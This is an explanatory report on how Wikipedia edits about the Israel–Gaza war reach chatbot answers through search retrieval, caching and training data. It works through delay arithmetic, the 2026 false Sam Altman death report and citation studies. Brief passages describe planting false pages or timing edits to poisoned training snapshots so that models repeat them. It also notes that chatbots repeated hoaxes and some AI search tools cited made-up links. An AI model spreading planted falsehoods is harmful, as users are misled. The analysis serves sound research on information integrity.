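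When the model searches, the wording of its queries affects which pages it finds. If a user asks, "Why did Hamas attack Israel?", the model might search for both "October 7 attacks causes" and "Hamas stated reasons October 7". The first query is likely to return Wikipedia's article on the attacks, while the second may return mostly news analysis and Hamas's own statements. The user typically sees neither query unless the product displays them.

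The language of the query matters too, because a model asked a question in Hebrew or Arabic may search in that language, in English, or in both. Each language has its own Wikipedia, with its own articles and editors, so adding "blockaded" to the English article doesn't change the Hebrew or Arabic one. A campaign that changes the English article may therefore have no effect on an answer that draws on another edition.

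An edit also won't reach the answer if the article ranks too low in the search results. This is more likely when the query is a narrow question that a news report answers directly than when it is the name of a person or event.

### Why the opening sentences are more likely to get through

Wikipedia's articles on the conflict are long, and a chatbot's software often passes only part of each page to the model. One common method splits the page into passages, scores each by how closely it matches the query, and keeps the best few. If the software splits a 15,000-word article into 100 equal passages and keeps three, the model receives only 3% of the article.

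An article's opening is more likely to be selected when the question is general. Wikipedia's guidelines ask editors to name the subject there, give the date and place, and summarise the main points, so the opening matches a query such as "October 7 attacks" well. A paragraph from the middle of the article might discuss one kibbutz without naming the attacks, so it would match the query less closely.

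Some software also treats an article's opening separately from the rest. Wikimedia Enterprise's sample data puts the opening text of the "Squirrel" article in a field called the abstract, separate from the full article. The example request in its *Getting Started* guide retrieves only the name, web address, date of last change and abstract of the "NASA" article. A developer who copied that example would not receive the body of any article.

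Length limits can also favour an article's opening. Anthropic's fetch tool lets developers cap how much text it takes from a page, and it cuts off anything beyond that. If the software reads the article from the top, the later sections are cut first.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the position of information in a model's input affects whether the model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested language models on questions accompanied by a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models generally did best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. If an article comes first in a chatbot's input, its opening therefore gets one of the better positions. But newer models handle long inputs better than the ones tested, and the experiment varied the order of documents, not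 the order of sections within an article.

All of this evidence is indirect. It makes it likely that answers include more from an article's opening than from its later sections, but it doesn't measure how much more. The opening's advantage can also disappear when the question is specific. If someone asks what forensic evidence investigators found after October 7, a passage from a later section could easily score higher than the opening, because editors keep that kind of detail there.

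"Blockaded" was therefore in one of the parts of the article most likely to reach answers to general questions. The 17,000 characters an editor removed from the "Gaza war" article in 2023 would rarely have reached those answers anyway. The removal matters more for a specific question, because the article no longer has the passage that would have matched it. The search might find the same information on another page, or the answer might omit it.

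Finally, the model rewrites what it receives, so an adjective that passed every earlier step can still disappear from the answer. The model could shorten "the blockaded Gaza Strip" to "Gaza" because the answer has to be brief or because the other pages in its input don't use the word "blockaded". A date or a death toll is harder to leave out when the user asked for it.

### Pickup delay and cache delay

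The time an edit takes to reach answers has two parts. The pickup delay, *P*, runs from the moment an editor saves a revision to the moment an outside system copies it. The cache delay, *C*, runs from that copying to the moment when answers can start using the new text in place of an older copy. The total delay, *D*, is their sum:

*D* = *P* + *C*

In the earlier example, an editor changed a word at 09:10 and another editor reverted the change at 14:40. Suppose a search engine copies the new version after 20 minutes, and a chatbot keeps using an older copy for three hours after that. The total delay is 3 hours 20 minutes, so the new word first reaches users at 12:30.

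The revert has to go through the same steps. If that also takes 3 hours 20 minutes, the word stays in answers until 18:00, more than three hours after its removal from Wikipedia. Users get it for five and a half hours, as long as it was on Wikipedia.

The two delays needn't be equal. If the revert takes 24 hours to get through, the word stays in answers until 14:40 the next day, which makes 26 hours and 10 minutes in total. In general, if the wording survives on Wikipedia for a time *L*, the edit takes *D*₁ to reach answers, and the revert takes *D*₂, then

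time in answers = *L* + *D*₂ − *D*₁

and the error outlives its removal by *D*₂. This holds only if an outside system copies the page before the revert. If none does, the error never reaches answers by this route.

Copying less often makes that kind of escape more likely, but it also makes the errors that do get through last longer. Suppose that a system copies an article at fixed intervals, at times unrelated to the editing, and uses each copy until it makes the next one. An error that lasts 42 minutes on Wikipedia would have these chances:

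| Time between copies | Chance of copying the error | How long the copy then stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 2.9% | 1 day |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 30 days |

Multiplying the chance by the duration gives about 42 minutes in every row, so slower copying doesn't reduce the average time that a short-lived error spends in the copy. Such errors are copied less often but stay longer.

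Real crawlers don't choose when to visit a page entirely at random. If a burst of edits brings a crawler back sooner, it is more likely to copy a vandalised page before the vandalism is repaired. It should also return soon after the repair, provided that the edits continue.

### Sam Altman's false death, 12 August 2026

The 42 minutes in the table is how long a false report of Sam Altman's death stayed in his Wikipedia biography. At 09:47 UTC on Wednesday 12 August 2026, somebody rewrote the biography to claim that the OpenAI chief executive had been assassinated in Seattle that day. A volunteer reverted the edit at 10:29, according to the technology site tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, which drew on the biography's revision history. RBC-Ukraine's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's report, gives the same two times. *Wikipedia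 editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026), published in the Signpost, also puts the interval at 42 minutes.

The false claim also appeared on Google, where people who searched for Altman's name saw 12 August as his date of death in a knowledge panel, the box of basic facts shown with search results. Google assembles these panels automatically from a database called the Knowledge Graph. The panel was neither a chatbot answer nor one of the AI-written summaries that Google also puts above its results. The blogger onyxdigital (2026), in *The correction runs on a different clock*, found no evidence that any language model repeated the claim after the revert.

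A screenshot of the panel appeared online at 12:36 UTC, 2 hours and 7 minutes after the revert. A second account put the death date back into the Wikipedia article at 12:39, too late to explain the screenshot, and another editor removed it within minutes. The screenshot could be older than the post, but if the person took it just before posting, Google was still showing the error after three times as long as Wikipedia had.

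Google didn't publish when it corrected the panel, but it announced on X that the date was no longer appearing. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) reproduced the post. X post IDs encode the time of posting, which for this post was about 16:07 UTC, so the correction came at most 5 hours and 38 minutes after the first revert. Complex's *No, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Isn't Dead*, citing Business Insider, described the error as lasting "a few hours", which is consistent with that limit.

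The false date took less than 2 hours and 49 minutes to reach the panel, because the screenshot shows it there by 12:36. The correction took between 2 hours 7 minutes and 5 hours 38 minutes, counting from the first revert and assuming the screenshot was fresh. Later edits may account for some of the time after 12:39, since Kolbe and colleagues reported that several temporary accounts briefly added the claim again.

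The screenshot shows another sign of delay. The vandal had put the whole biography into the past tense, but the panel gave a death date while still describing Altman as the current CEO of OpenAI. Google's software had either added the date without updating the description, or restored the description but not yet removed the date. A chatbot that combined a new passage with an old summary could contradict itself in a similar way.

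In its post, Google blamed people who vandalise "public info sources", without naming Wikipedia, and said nobody at Google had made the change by hand. According to Complex, panels draw on hundreds of sources, and Google acknowledges that Wikipedia is one it commonly uses. The timing and the matching date make Wikipedia by far the most likely origin. The date could still have reached Google through another database, such as Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone can edit and that stores facts as separate entries.

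Another reported case is a reason to be careful with this inference. According to onyxdigital, reports claimed that vandals had done the same to a second AI executive's biography the next day, and that Google had again shown a false death date. The blogger read six months of that article's edits and found no such vandalism. A personal blog is a weak source, but anyone can repeat this check in the public page history. If Google's panel showed a false date for the second executive, it didn't come from his Wikipedia article.

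Forty-two minutes was slow by Wikipedia's standards. The Wikimedia Foundation told reporters that volunteers fix most vandalism within ten minutes, and that they had reverted the edits to Altman's page in one to 43 minutes. Administrators then limited editing of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits. Those protections kept later errors on Wikipedia brief, but they couldn't correct a copy Google already held.

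The error was also unusually easy to notice, because Altman is famous, the claim was clearly false, and screenshots spread quickly on X and Reddit. Google thanked people for reporting it. By contrast, if a chatbot company still held a copy of an article on Gaza with the disputed word "blockaded" after editors had removed it, few users would recognise the answer as outdated. The wording would probably last until the company's software next refreshed its copy.

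Delays of this kind are much older than chatbots. In 2005, a Wikipedia biography falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. After Wikipedia corrected the biography, Seigenthaler found that the claim stayed up for three more weeks on Answers.com and Reference.com, which republished Wikipedia's text.

Tools that write answers from search results can also repeat hoaxes from sources other than Wikipedia. According to onyxdigital, DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool told users in June 2026 that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. It had combined a joke campaign on Reddit, a fabricated local news site and a real report of a rabies death in Ohio. This case is closer to a chatbot answer than Altman's is, but the account doesn't include the times needed to calculate either delay.

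### Timed tests of chatbots

Measuring how quickly a chatbot reflects a change to a web page requires knowing when the page changed and then asking about it repeatedly. The journalist Thomas Germain ran a simple version of this test for the BBC in February 2026. He put a false article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude was not. A new page can therefore reach search-based answers within a day when almost nothing else on the web covers the subject. An edit to the October 7 article has to compete with thousands of other pages, so the result is a poor guide to how often such an edit would appear in chatbot answers.

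Marketing firms also run timed tests, and they have an interest in the results because they sell advice on getting clients into chatbot answers. A test by the agency Seer Interactive used 361 responses from seven platforms, an average of about 52 each. If a platform used the new information in half of 52 independent responses, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because repeated answers to similar questions aren't fully independent. A test of this size could reveal a large difference between platforms, but it couldn't reliably rank platforms with similar results.

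An outdated answer is also hard to interpret without a record of what the chatbot retrieved. For example, the outdated answers about the Pope in the EBU's test can't be used to measure retrieval delay, because they could have come from the models' weights.

Researchers could use Wikipedia's page histories to run a better test without vandalising any articles. They could choose articles that editors had just changed, ask each chatbot the same question every ten minutes, and save the pages it cited. The delay for the edit would be the time from the edit to the first answer with the new wording. If editors later reversed the change, the delay for the correction would be the time from the reversal to the last answer with that wording.

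## How often search-based answers draw on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the site chatbots cite most in most published counts, but the measured rate varies widely. In February 2026, English Wikipedia appeared in fewer than a tenth of answers about the day's news. A few months earlier, chatbots had cited Wikipedia for four in five questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked.

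### Fourteen days of news questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a detail such as a figure, a place or an exact quotation. Over the 14 days, the chatbots gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions. They had web search switched on and instructions to cite their sources.

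| Correct answers (%) | US & Canada | Afrique | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
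| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

These scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because the correct answer was always among five options. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Accuracy also depended heavily on search. With search switched off, the retested models got only 51–61% of the US and Canada questions right.

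Most of the 1,497 errors came from retrieval. In 39% of them, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a page on the same subject with different details. When a chatbot found the right page, it usually gave the right answer.

English Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 79.9 citations a day, ahead of the BBC with 61.8 and Al Jazeera with 26.9. The BBC's total came mostly from Grok 4, which cited it more than 40 times a day. Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never cited the BBC, probably in part because it restricts automated copying of its site.

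Even so, most answers didn't cite English Wikipedia. The six chatbots gave a total of 900 answers a day, so its 79.9 daily citations can have appeared in at most 9% of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the Gemini models' citations were redirect links that hid the page's address.

### Questions in Hindi and Arabic

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. English Wikipedia was the site they cited most for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of the citations, ahead of the English-language Hindustan Times (2.5%) and the Hindi outlet Aaj Tak (2.2%). One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language shipping site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

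Language may not explain the whole gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local news, which the chatbots handled badly in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have returned more English pages than a user in Delhi would get.

Answers to Arabic questions were much more accurate, only 2.1 percentage points below those for the US and Canada. English Wikipedia was still among the three most-cited sites for Arabic questions. A change to an English article can therefore reach someone who asks in Arabic, even if the Arabic article hasn't changed. The paper reports that English Wikipedia was in the top three for five of the six services, but Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports it for all six. The study didn't test Hebrew.

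### Retrieved, cited or decisive

A citation count can't measure how much Wikipedia affected the answers, because a chatbot can retrieve an article that its answer never cites. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited nothing in 15% of its answers but had the third-highest accuracy, so it probably used retrieved pages in some of those answers.

An answer can also cite an article that didn't determine what it said. In one of the examples that Suzgun and colleagues published, Claude had to find the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. It cited Wikipedia, where it had found a figure of just under 3 million Canadian dollars, but it chose 3.6 million, a number from a student newspaper. (The BBC had reported less than 5 million.)

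Wikipedia did determine Grok's answer to a question about the average audience of *Dawson's Creek*. Grok took the viewing figures for each season from Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and answered "five million". The BBC article gave a figure of about six million. Both answers count equally in a table of citations, although only Grok's depended on what Wikipedia's editors wrote.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools and reported in Columbia Journalism Review that some of them cited made-up links.

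To show that a Wikipedia article determined an answer's wording, a researcher has to give the model the same retrieved pages with and without the article and compare the answers. Chatbot companies can do this easily, but outsiders rarely see everything the software retrieved. Outsiders can instead check answers for distinctive phrases from the article, though this wouldn't work well for "blockaded", since many news reports also use that word about Gaza.

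### Wikipedia and Al Jazeera in answers about the conflict

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank that strongly supports Israel, studied the sources chatbots cite on the conflict. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), FDD researchers wrote neutral questions on the war in Gaza, the war in Ukraine, and tensions between China and Taiwan. For each subject, six questions were about breaking news, seven were about history, and seven asked for analysis.

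The researchers then reworded the questions to favour each side. In the neutral set, they asked what caused the war in Gaza. In the pro-Palestinian version, they asked how Israeli blockade and occupation had contributed to it, and in the pro-Israel version, they asked how Hamas's attack had led to it. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, they put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in a new chat and ending with "Cite your sources."

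FDD's main finding was that 57% of responses cited "state-aligned propaganda". Its own regional experts chose which outlets to put in that category. They included Al Jazeera because Qatar's government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts the press. They left out the BBC, which also gets public money, because they judged it editorially independent. The label therefore depends on who controls an outlet, not on whether the cited article was accurate. Classifying Al Jazeera as independent would lower the 57% figure.

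In the same data, the chatbots cited Wikipedia most often, with 556 citations. Congress.gov came second, and Al Jazeera had 228 citations. FDD reported that the chatbots cited Wikipedia for 80% of questions and Al Jazeera for 52%. These are probably the shares of questions for which at least one of the three chatbots cited the site, since 228 citations are too few to cover 52% of more than 500 answers.

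Wikipedia averaged about one citation per answer in FDD's study, roughly 12 times the rate for English Wikipedia in the BBC news test. The most likely reason is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. About 70% of FDD's questions asked for history or analysis, and a question such as "What is the two-state solution?" closely matches an encyclopedia article. For the BBC test, Suzgun and colleagues asked about details from that day's news, many of which wouldn't have been in Wikipedia yet. Search-based answers therefore seem likely to draw more on news outlets than on Wikipedia for breaking events, and to use Wikipedia more for background. FDD's report doesn't separate the results by type of question, which would have tested this directly.

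Another difference is that FDD's researchers typed into the ordinary chat pages, while Suzgun and colleagues used the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. When FDD repeated questions through the developer interfaces, Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the Gaza questions instead of 70%, although Wikipedia remained the most-cited source. Counts from developer interfaces may therefore differ considerably from what ordinary users see.

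Slanting the questions barely changed how often chatbots cited Al Jazeera. At least one chatbot cited it for 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza and 65% of the pro-Israel ones. Wording can still greatly affect accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues inserted a false detail into questions about US and Canadian news, accuracy fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

FDD's examples show that a citation to Al Jazeera doesn't prove the answer followed it. When asked which areas of Gaza were under Israeli military control, ChatGPT said that more than 50% of the territory was. It cited an Al Jazeera article whose headline described 70% of Gaza as no-go zones, and a Palestinian site that put the share in militarised zones or under displacement orders at about 81%. The three numbers may measure different things, but ChatGPT didn't repeat either headline.

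Wikipedia and Al Jazeera probably appear so often partly because they are free to read and allow search software to access them, while many newspapers charge readers or block AI companies. *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew more on Al Jazeera than on the BBC for news, and attributed this partly to inconsistent rules on licensing and blocking. Blocking chatbots may protect a newspaper's income, but it also makes their answers rely more on the remaining sources.

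### What the chatbots told the Free Beacon

The Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* is much weaker evidence. The Free Beacon, a conservative American news site that supports Israel, asked chatbots which outlets they relied on for information about the conflict. ChatGPT ranked Al Jazeera and Reuters first for the past month, followed by the Associated Press and Haaretz. Gemini, Perplexity and Grok also named Al Jazeera among their most reliable sources.

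The Free Beacon asked ChatGPT about the news outlets it cites instead of counting citations in actual answers. ChatGPT's model has no record of what it cited to millions of other users over a month, so its "rough breakdown" was a plausible guess. The reporters classed outlets as pro-Israel or anti-Israel themselves, and the article doesn't describe how. Because they asked about news outlets, the replies also can't show whether ChatGPT relied more on Wikipedia than on Al Jazeera.

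The Free Beacon suggests that ChatGPT's reliance on Al Jazeera may explain why it found strong evidence of genocide in Gaza. UN reports, Wikipedia or the model's training could also have produced that answer, and the Free Beacon didn't test any of these explanations.

### The same search from four places

The pages available to a chatbot can also depend on the user's location. *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) used automated browsers to run identical searches on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. It compared 27 queries about the conflict, such as "Hamas", with 27 on ordinary subjects, such as how to tie a tie.

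To compare two lists of results, the researchers first measured how much they overlapped in the top result, then in the top two, the top three, and so on. They gave each step 70% of the weight of the one before, so differences near the top counted most:

*D* = 1 − 0.3 × (*A*₁ + 0.7*A*₂ + 0.7²*A*₃ + …)

*A*₁ is 1 if both lists have the same top result and 0 otherwise, *A*₂ is the share of the top two results that both lists contain, and so on. *D* is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. Swapping the first two results in one of two identical lists gives a *D* of 0.3, while swapping the ninth and tenth gives only 0.002. This greater weight on the top results suits chatbots, since they often read only the first few.

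Results differed more between countries than within them, and this gap was larger for queries about the conflict. Setting each browser to the local language increased the differences. A short browsing history appeared to increase them further, but that increase was statistically significant only on Google.

News sites made up 61% of the different sites that Google returned for conflict queries, and reference sites made up 17%. On DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, reference sites made up 7–8%. These percentages count each site once, however often it appeared, so they understate Wikipedia's share of the results if it appeared repeatedly.

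The political slant varied too. On Google and DuckDuckGo, the top three results tended to include fewer pro-Palestinian news articles than the full list did, according to both human raters and ChatGPT. But the raters and ChatGPT often disagreed about individual articles, and ChatGPT called many more of them neutral. The researchers collected these results from ordinary search engines in spring 2024, and a chatbot may not pass its user's location or language to the search engine. If it does, two people asking the same question in Tel Aviv and Riyadh could get answers based on different pages.

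### ChatGPT's drop in September 2025

Marketing firms count citations on a much larger scale, and their data show that Wikipedia's share can change quickly. According to Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025), ChatGPT suddenly began citing Wikipedia and Reddit far less in September 2025. Semrush's data covered more than 100 million citations, and the marketing agency Stan Ventures, in its summary of them, dated the change to around 11 September.

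Digital Thrive AI's *Top 10 Most Cited Domains AI Assistants Reference Guide*, another secondary account, reports a fall for Wikipedia from about 55% to below 20%. The earlier figure looks inconsistent with MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month*, which put Wikipedia at nearly 13% of ChatGPT's citations that summer. Both could be right if the 55% is a share of answers. For example, if every answer cited five pages and half of the answers included one Wikipedia article, Wikipedia would appear in 50% of answers but account for only 10% of citations.

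Wikipedia's share of citations also depends on which questions are asked. Goodie, a marketing company, put it at 3.4% across several chatbots in October 2025, while Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* put it at 13.15% for ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Walmart came fourth in Similarweb's list, which suggests that many of the questions were about shopping. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often chatbots cite Wikipedia when asked about Gaza.

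Search marketers noticed that the September drop coincided with a change at Google, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Seer Interactive tracked the same questions from November 2025 to February 2026 and found that Wikipedia had recovered some of its share. FDD began its study three weeks after the drop and still found Wikipedia well ahead of every other source.

Citation shares have continued to change sharply. In August 2026, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell by 86% within weeks, from 3.83% to 0.52%, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). If Wikipedia's share fell similarly, a campaign that had spent months editing it to influence ChatGPT could lose much of its audience even if none of its edits were reverted.

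### AI Overviews and Wikipedia's readers

Search-based answers can also reduce the number of people who read Wikipedia itself. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured this for AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 and began doing so in the European Union in 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe.

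The researchers could therefore compare the same articles in different languages, before and after the change. They used Wikimedia's public counts of visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024, for about 500,000 articles in English and German and 531,000 in English and French. Their model was:

expected visits = exp(*a* + *m* + *β* × English × After)

The term *a* allows for each article's usual popularity in each language, and *m* allows for changes that affect both languages in a given month. English × After equals 1 for English articles from May 2024 on and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra change in English.

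Average monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or to 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or to 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English visits fell by about 5.5% relative to German. The model's estimates were 5.45% against German and 4.82% against French, or about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month.

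This comparison assumes that, without AI Overviews, English traffic would have changed by the same proportion as German and French traffic. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Europeans in 2024, chatbots may have caused part of the fall. But many of the English readers were outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches, so the effect on searches that displayed one was probably larger than 5%.

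With fewer readers, errors are likely to take longer to be noticed. If each reader has the same small chance of reporting an error, losing 5% of readers makes the expected wait for the first report about 5% longer, and losing half of them doubles it. With 5% fewer readers, the false report of Sam Altman's death would have lasted about 44 minutes instead of 42. The delay matters more on a little-read article about a West Bank village, where an error might already stay for months.

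People who see a Wikipedia error only in a chatbot's answer are less likely to correct it, because they don't have the article in front of them. Most readers can't edit the conflict's articles directly, but they can request a correction on the talk page, and some eventually become editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that volunteers contribute more when they have a larger audience, but didn't measure whether the lost visits have reduced editing. If they have, the effect on these articles could take years to appear, because new editors need 500 edits before they can edit them.

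## From a Wikipedia snapshot to a trained model: the steps and the delays

When an editor added "blockaded" to the first sentence of the October 7 article in February 2026, the weights of existing models did not change. For the word to reach an answer through training, a developer has to copy the article while the word is there, keep that copy through several rounds of cleaning, train a model on it, and release the model. This usually takes months, and people may then use the model for years.

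Most companies publish little about these steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training text along with its weights. The Olmo 3 models are small by commercial standards, and companies such as OpenAI and Google probably do many things differently, but the basic order of the steps is similar.

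### Snapshots and web crawls

A developer can get a Wikipedia article by downloading a snapshot of the whole site. The Wikimedia Foundation used to produce free snapshots twice a month, according to a staff member in *SQL metadata files problem*, an entry on Phabricator, the Foundation's public list of technical tasks. It cut this to once a month in January 2026, according to the Phabricator entry *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026).

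The same article can also reach developers through a web crawl, a bulk copy of pages from across the internet. Many developers start with the free archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit. Its crawler collected 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August 2026, and the archive was online by 24 August, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About two-thirds of those pages had addresses that earlier crawls had visited. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 77% for the June crawl. A Wikipedia article and the copies of it on other websites can therefore appear in several crawls, each time with the wording they had on the day they were collected.

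The Olmo 3 developers used web pages from 104 Common Crawl archives, ending on 31 December 2024, and a separate copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. That copy predates the October 7 attacks by seven months, so it doesn't include the article on them. The models could have learned from that article only through later material, mainly the web crawls of late 2023 and 2024.

### The chance of capture

A snapshot's chance of containing a disputed wording is roughly the share of time that the wording was in the article. A monthly snapshot would almost certainly miss the false report of Sam Altman's death, which lasted 42 minutes, and include "blockaded". Snapshots taken during the twelve-month freeze on the Zionism article's sentence about "as few Palestinian Arabs as possible" were even more likely to include that sentence, because editors weren't allowed to change it.

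Wording that editors keep removing and restoring falls between these cases. Suppose "reportedly" was in the article on sexual violence for 80% of a given period. A developer who uses one snapshot from that period has an 80% chance of getting the word. A developer who instead uses 20 web crawls, each with one copy of the article, gets about 16 copies with the word and four without, so the model learns from a mixture close to the article's history.

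Using many crawls also makes it more likely that the data will include a short-lived edit. A wording that stood for 1% of the time has a 1% chance of being in any one crawl, but about an 18% chance of being in at least one of 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰). Even then, it would usually be in only one of the 20 copies.

These odds hold only if the timing of edits is unrelated to the timing of snapshots. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues warned in 2023 that predictable snapshot dates are a weakness in training datasets.

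### Cleaning the text and removing duplicates

Snapshots contain formatting codes that developers don't want a model to learn. The Olmo 3 collection uses text that a program had already stripped of this markup, and it leaves out entries of 25 words or fewer. Such programs usually remove footnotes too. When they do, the training text keeps the source of a death toll only if the article names it in the sentence itself, for example with "according to B'Tselem".

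The snapshot files that developers commonly use also leave out talk pages, so they would not include Jimmy Wales's objection to the opening of the "Gaza genocide" article. A web crawl might still pick it up.

Web pages need much more cleaning. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and cut them to 38.8 billion by removing spam, pages that were too short or too long, and text that wasn't in English. They then removed duplicates in three rounds:

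- Exact copies made up 67% of what was left.
- Near-identical pages, such as the same article with a different header, made up 23% of the remainder. From each group of near-identical pages, the software kept the one with the latest crawl date.
- Passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly accounted for 14% of the remaining text. The software kept at least one copy of each.

When only the latest of a group of near-identical pages is kept, which wording survives is again a matter of chance. If 16 copies of an article contain "reportedly" and four don't, and the newest is one of the four, the word disappears from that group. But the software looked for near-identical pages separately within each of 32 parts of the collection, so copies in different parts could both survive.

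Whether two versions count as duplicates depends on how much of the article changed. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, a training collection of openly licensed text, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Replacing one word affects at most 20 of these sequences. A 15,000-word article has 14,981 of them, so one replacement changes about 0.1%. The versions with and without "blockaded" would therefore be duplicates, and only one would be kept. Both would be kept only if they differed by about 75 single-word changes, well spread out.

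Large passages deleted from Wikipedia can therefore remain in training text. In November 2023, an editor deleted about 17,000 characters, including forensic accounts, from the "Gaza war" article, but a crawler may have copied the page before then. If the shortened article differed enough from that copy, a developer's software would keep both versions, and a model could learn from the deleted accounts even though nobody had restored them.

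### Stated and real data cutoffs

Because web crawls contain older copies of Wikipedia articles, a model's knowledge of an article may also be older than the model's stated data cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested this with monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured how well various models predicted the first 512 tokens of each version.

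Their measure was perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that developers use in training:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over all tokens)

Low perplexity means that the model gave high probabilities to the words in the text. The model best fits the Wikipedia text from the month with the lowest average perplexity. The researchers called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

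| Models | Wikipedia copy that developers added | Best-fitting version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | mid-2019 |
| Falcon RW | none | around January 2020 |

RedPajama's best-fitting version was more than three years older than its snapshot. Cheng and colleagues searched its training text for Wikipedia articles and close copies, and found that more than 80% were versions from before 2023. Most came from web crawls, and the software that should have removed duplicates had missed many of them, including some that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

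The Falcon RW result is more surprising, because the model's developers had excluded every page on wikipedia.org. The model still trained on Wikipedia text that other websites had copied, so blocking wikipedia.org alone doesn't keep Wikipedia's wording out of a model.

Pythia and the other two models in the first row matched their snapshot because their developers had included it three times in the training data and used relatively little web text. Another version of Pythia, trained on deduplicated data, matched an older Wikipedia. Repeating a snapshot therefore seems to make a model match that snapshot's date more closely.

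All of these models are at least two years old, and a better fit to a 2019 text doesn't prove that a model will give 2019 answers. But the test used the openings of articles, where "blockaded" and many of the other disputed words appear. It covered only articles that had existed since 2016. The Zionism article is more than twenty years old, so a new wording there has to compete with many years of older copies. A new wording in the October 7 article should face less competition, because copies of that article date only from October 2023 onwards.

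The real cutoff can also be later than the snapshot's date. Olmo 3's separate Wikipedia copy is from March 2023, but its web crawls run for another 21 months and probably include newer versions of many articles.

Some developers acknowledge that a single cutoff date isn't enough. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 Sonnet says the training data ends in July 2025 but the model's knowledge is reliable only up to January 2025. One reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data has less about the last few months before the cutoff.

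### Wikipedia's share of the training text

Developers don't have to use each source in proportion to its size. The best-known example is GPT-3, whose training mixture OpenAI published in 2020. Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the 499 billion available tokens, or 0.6%, but OpenAI gave it 3% of the mixture. Training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but covered less than half of the main web collection.

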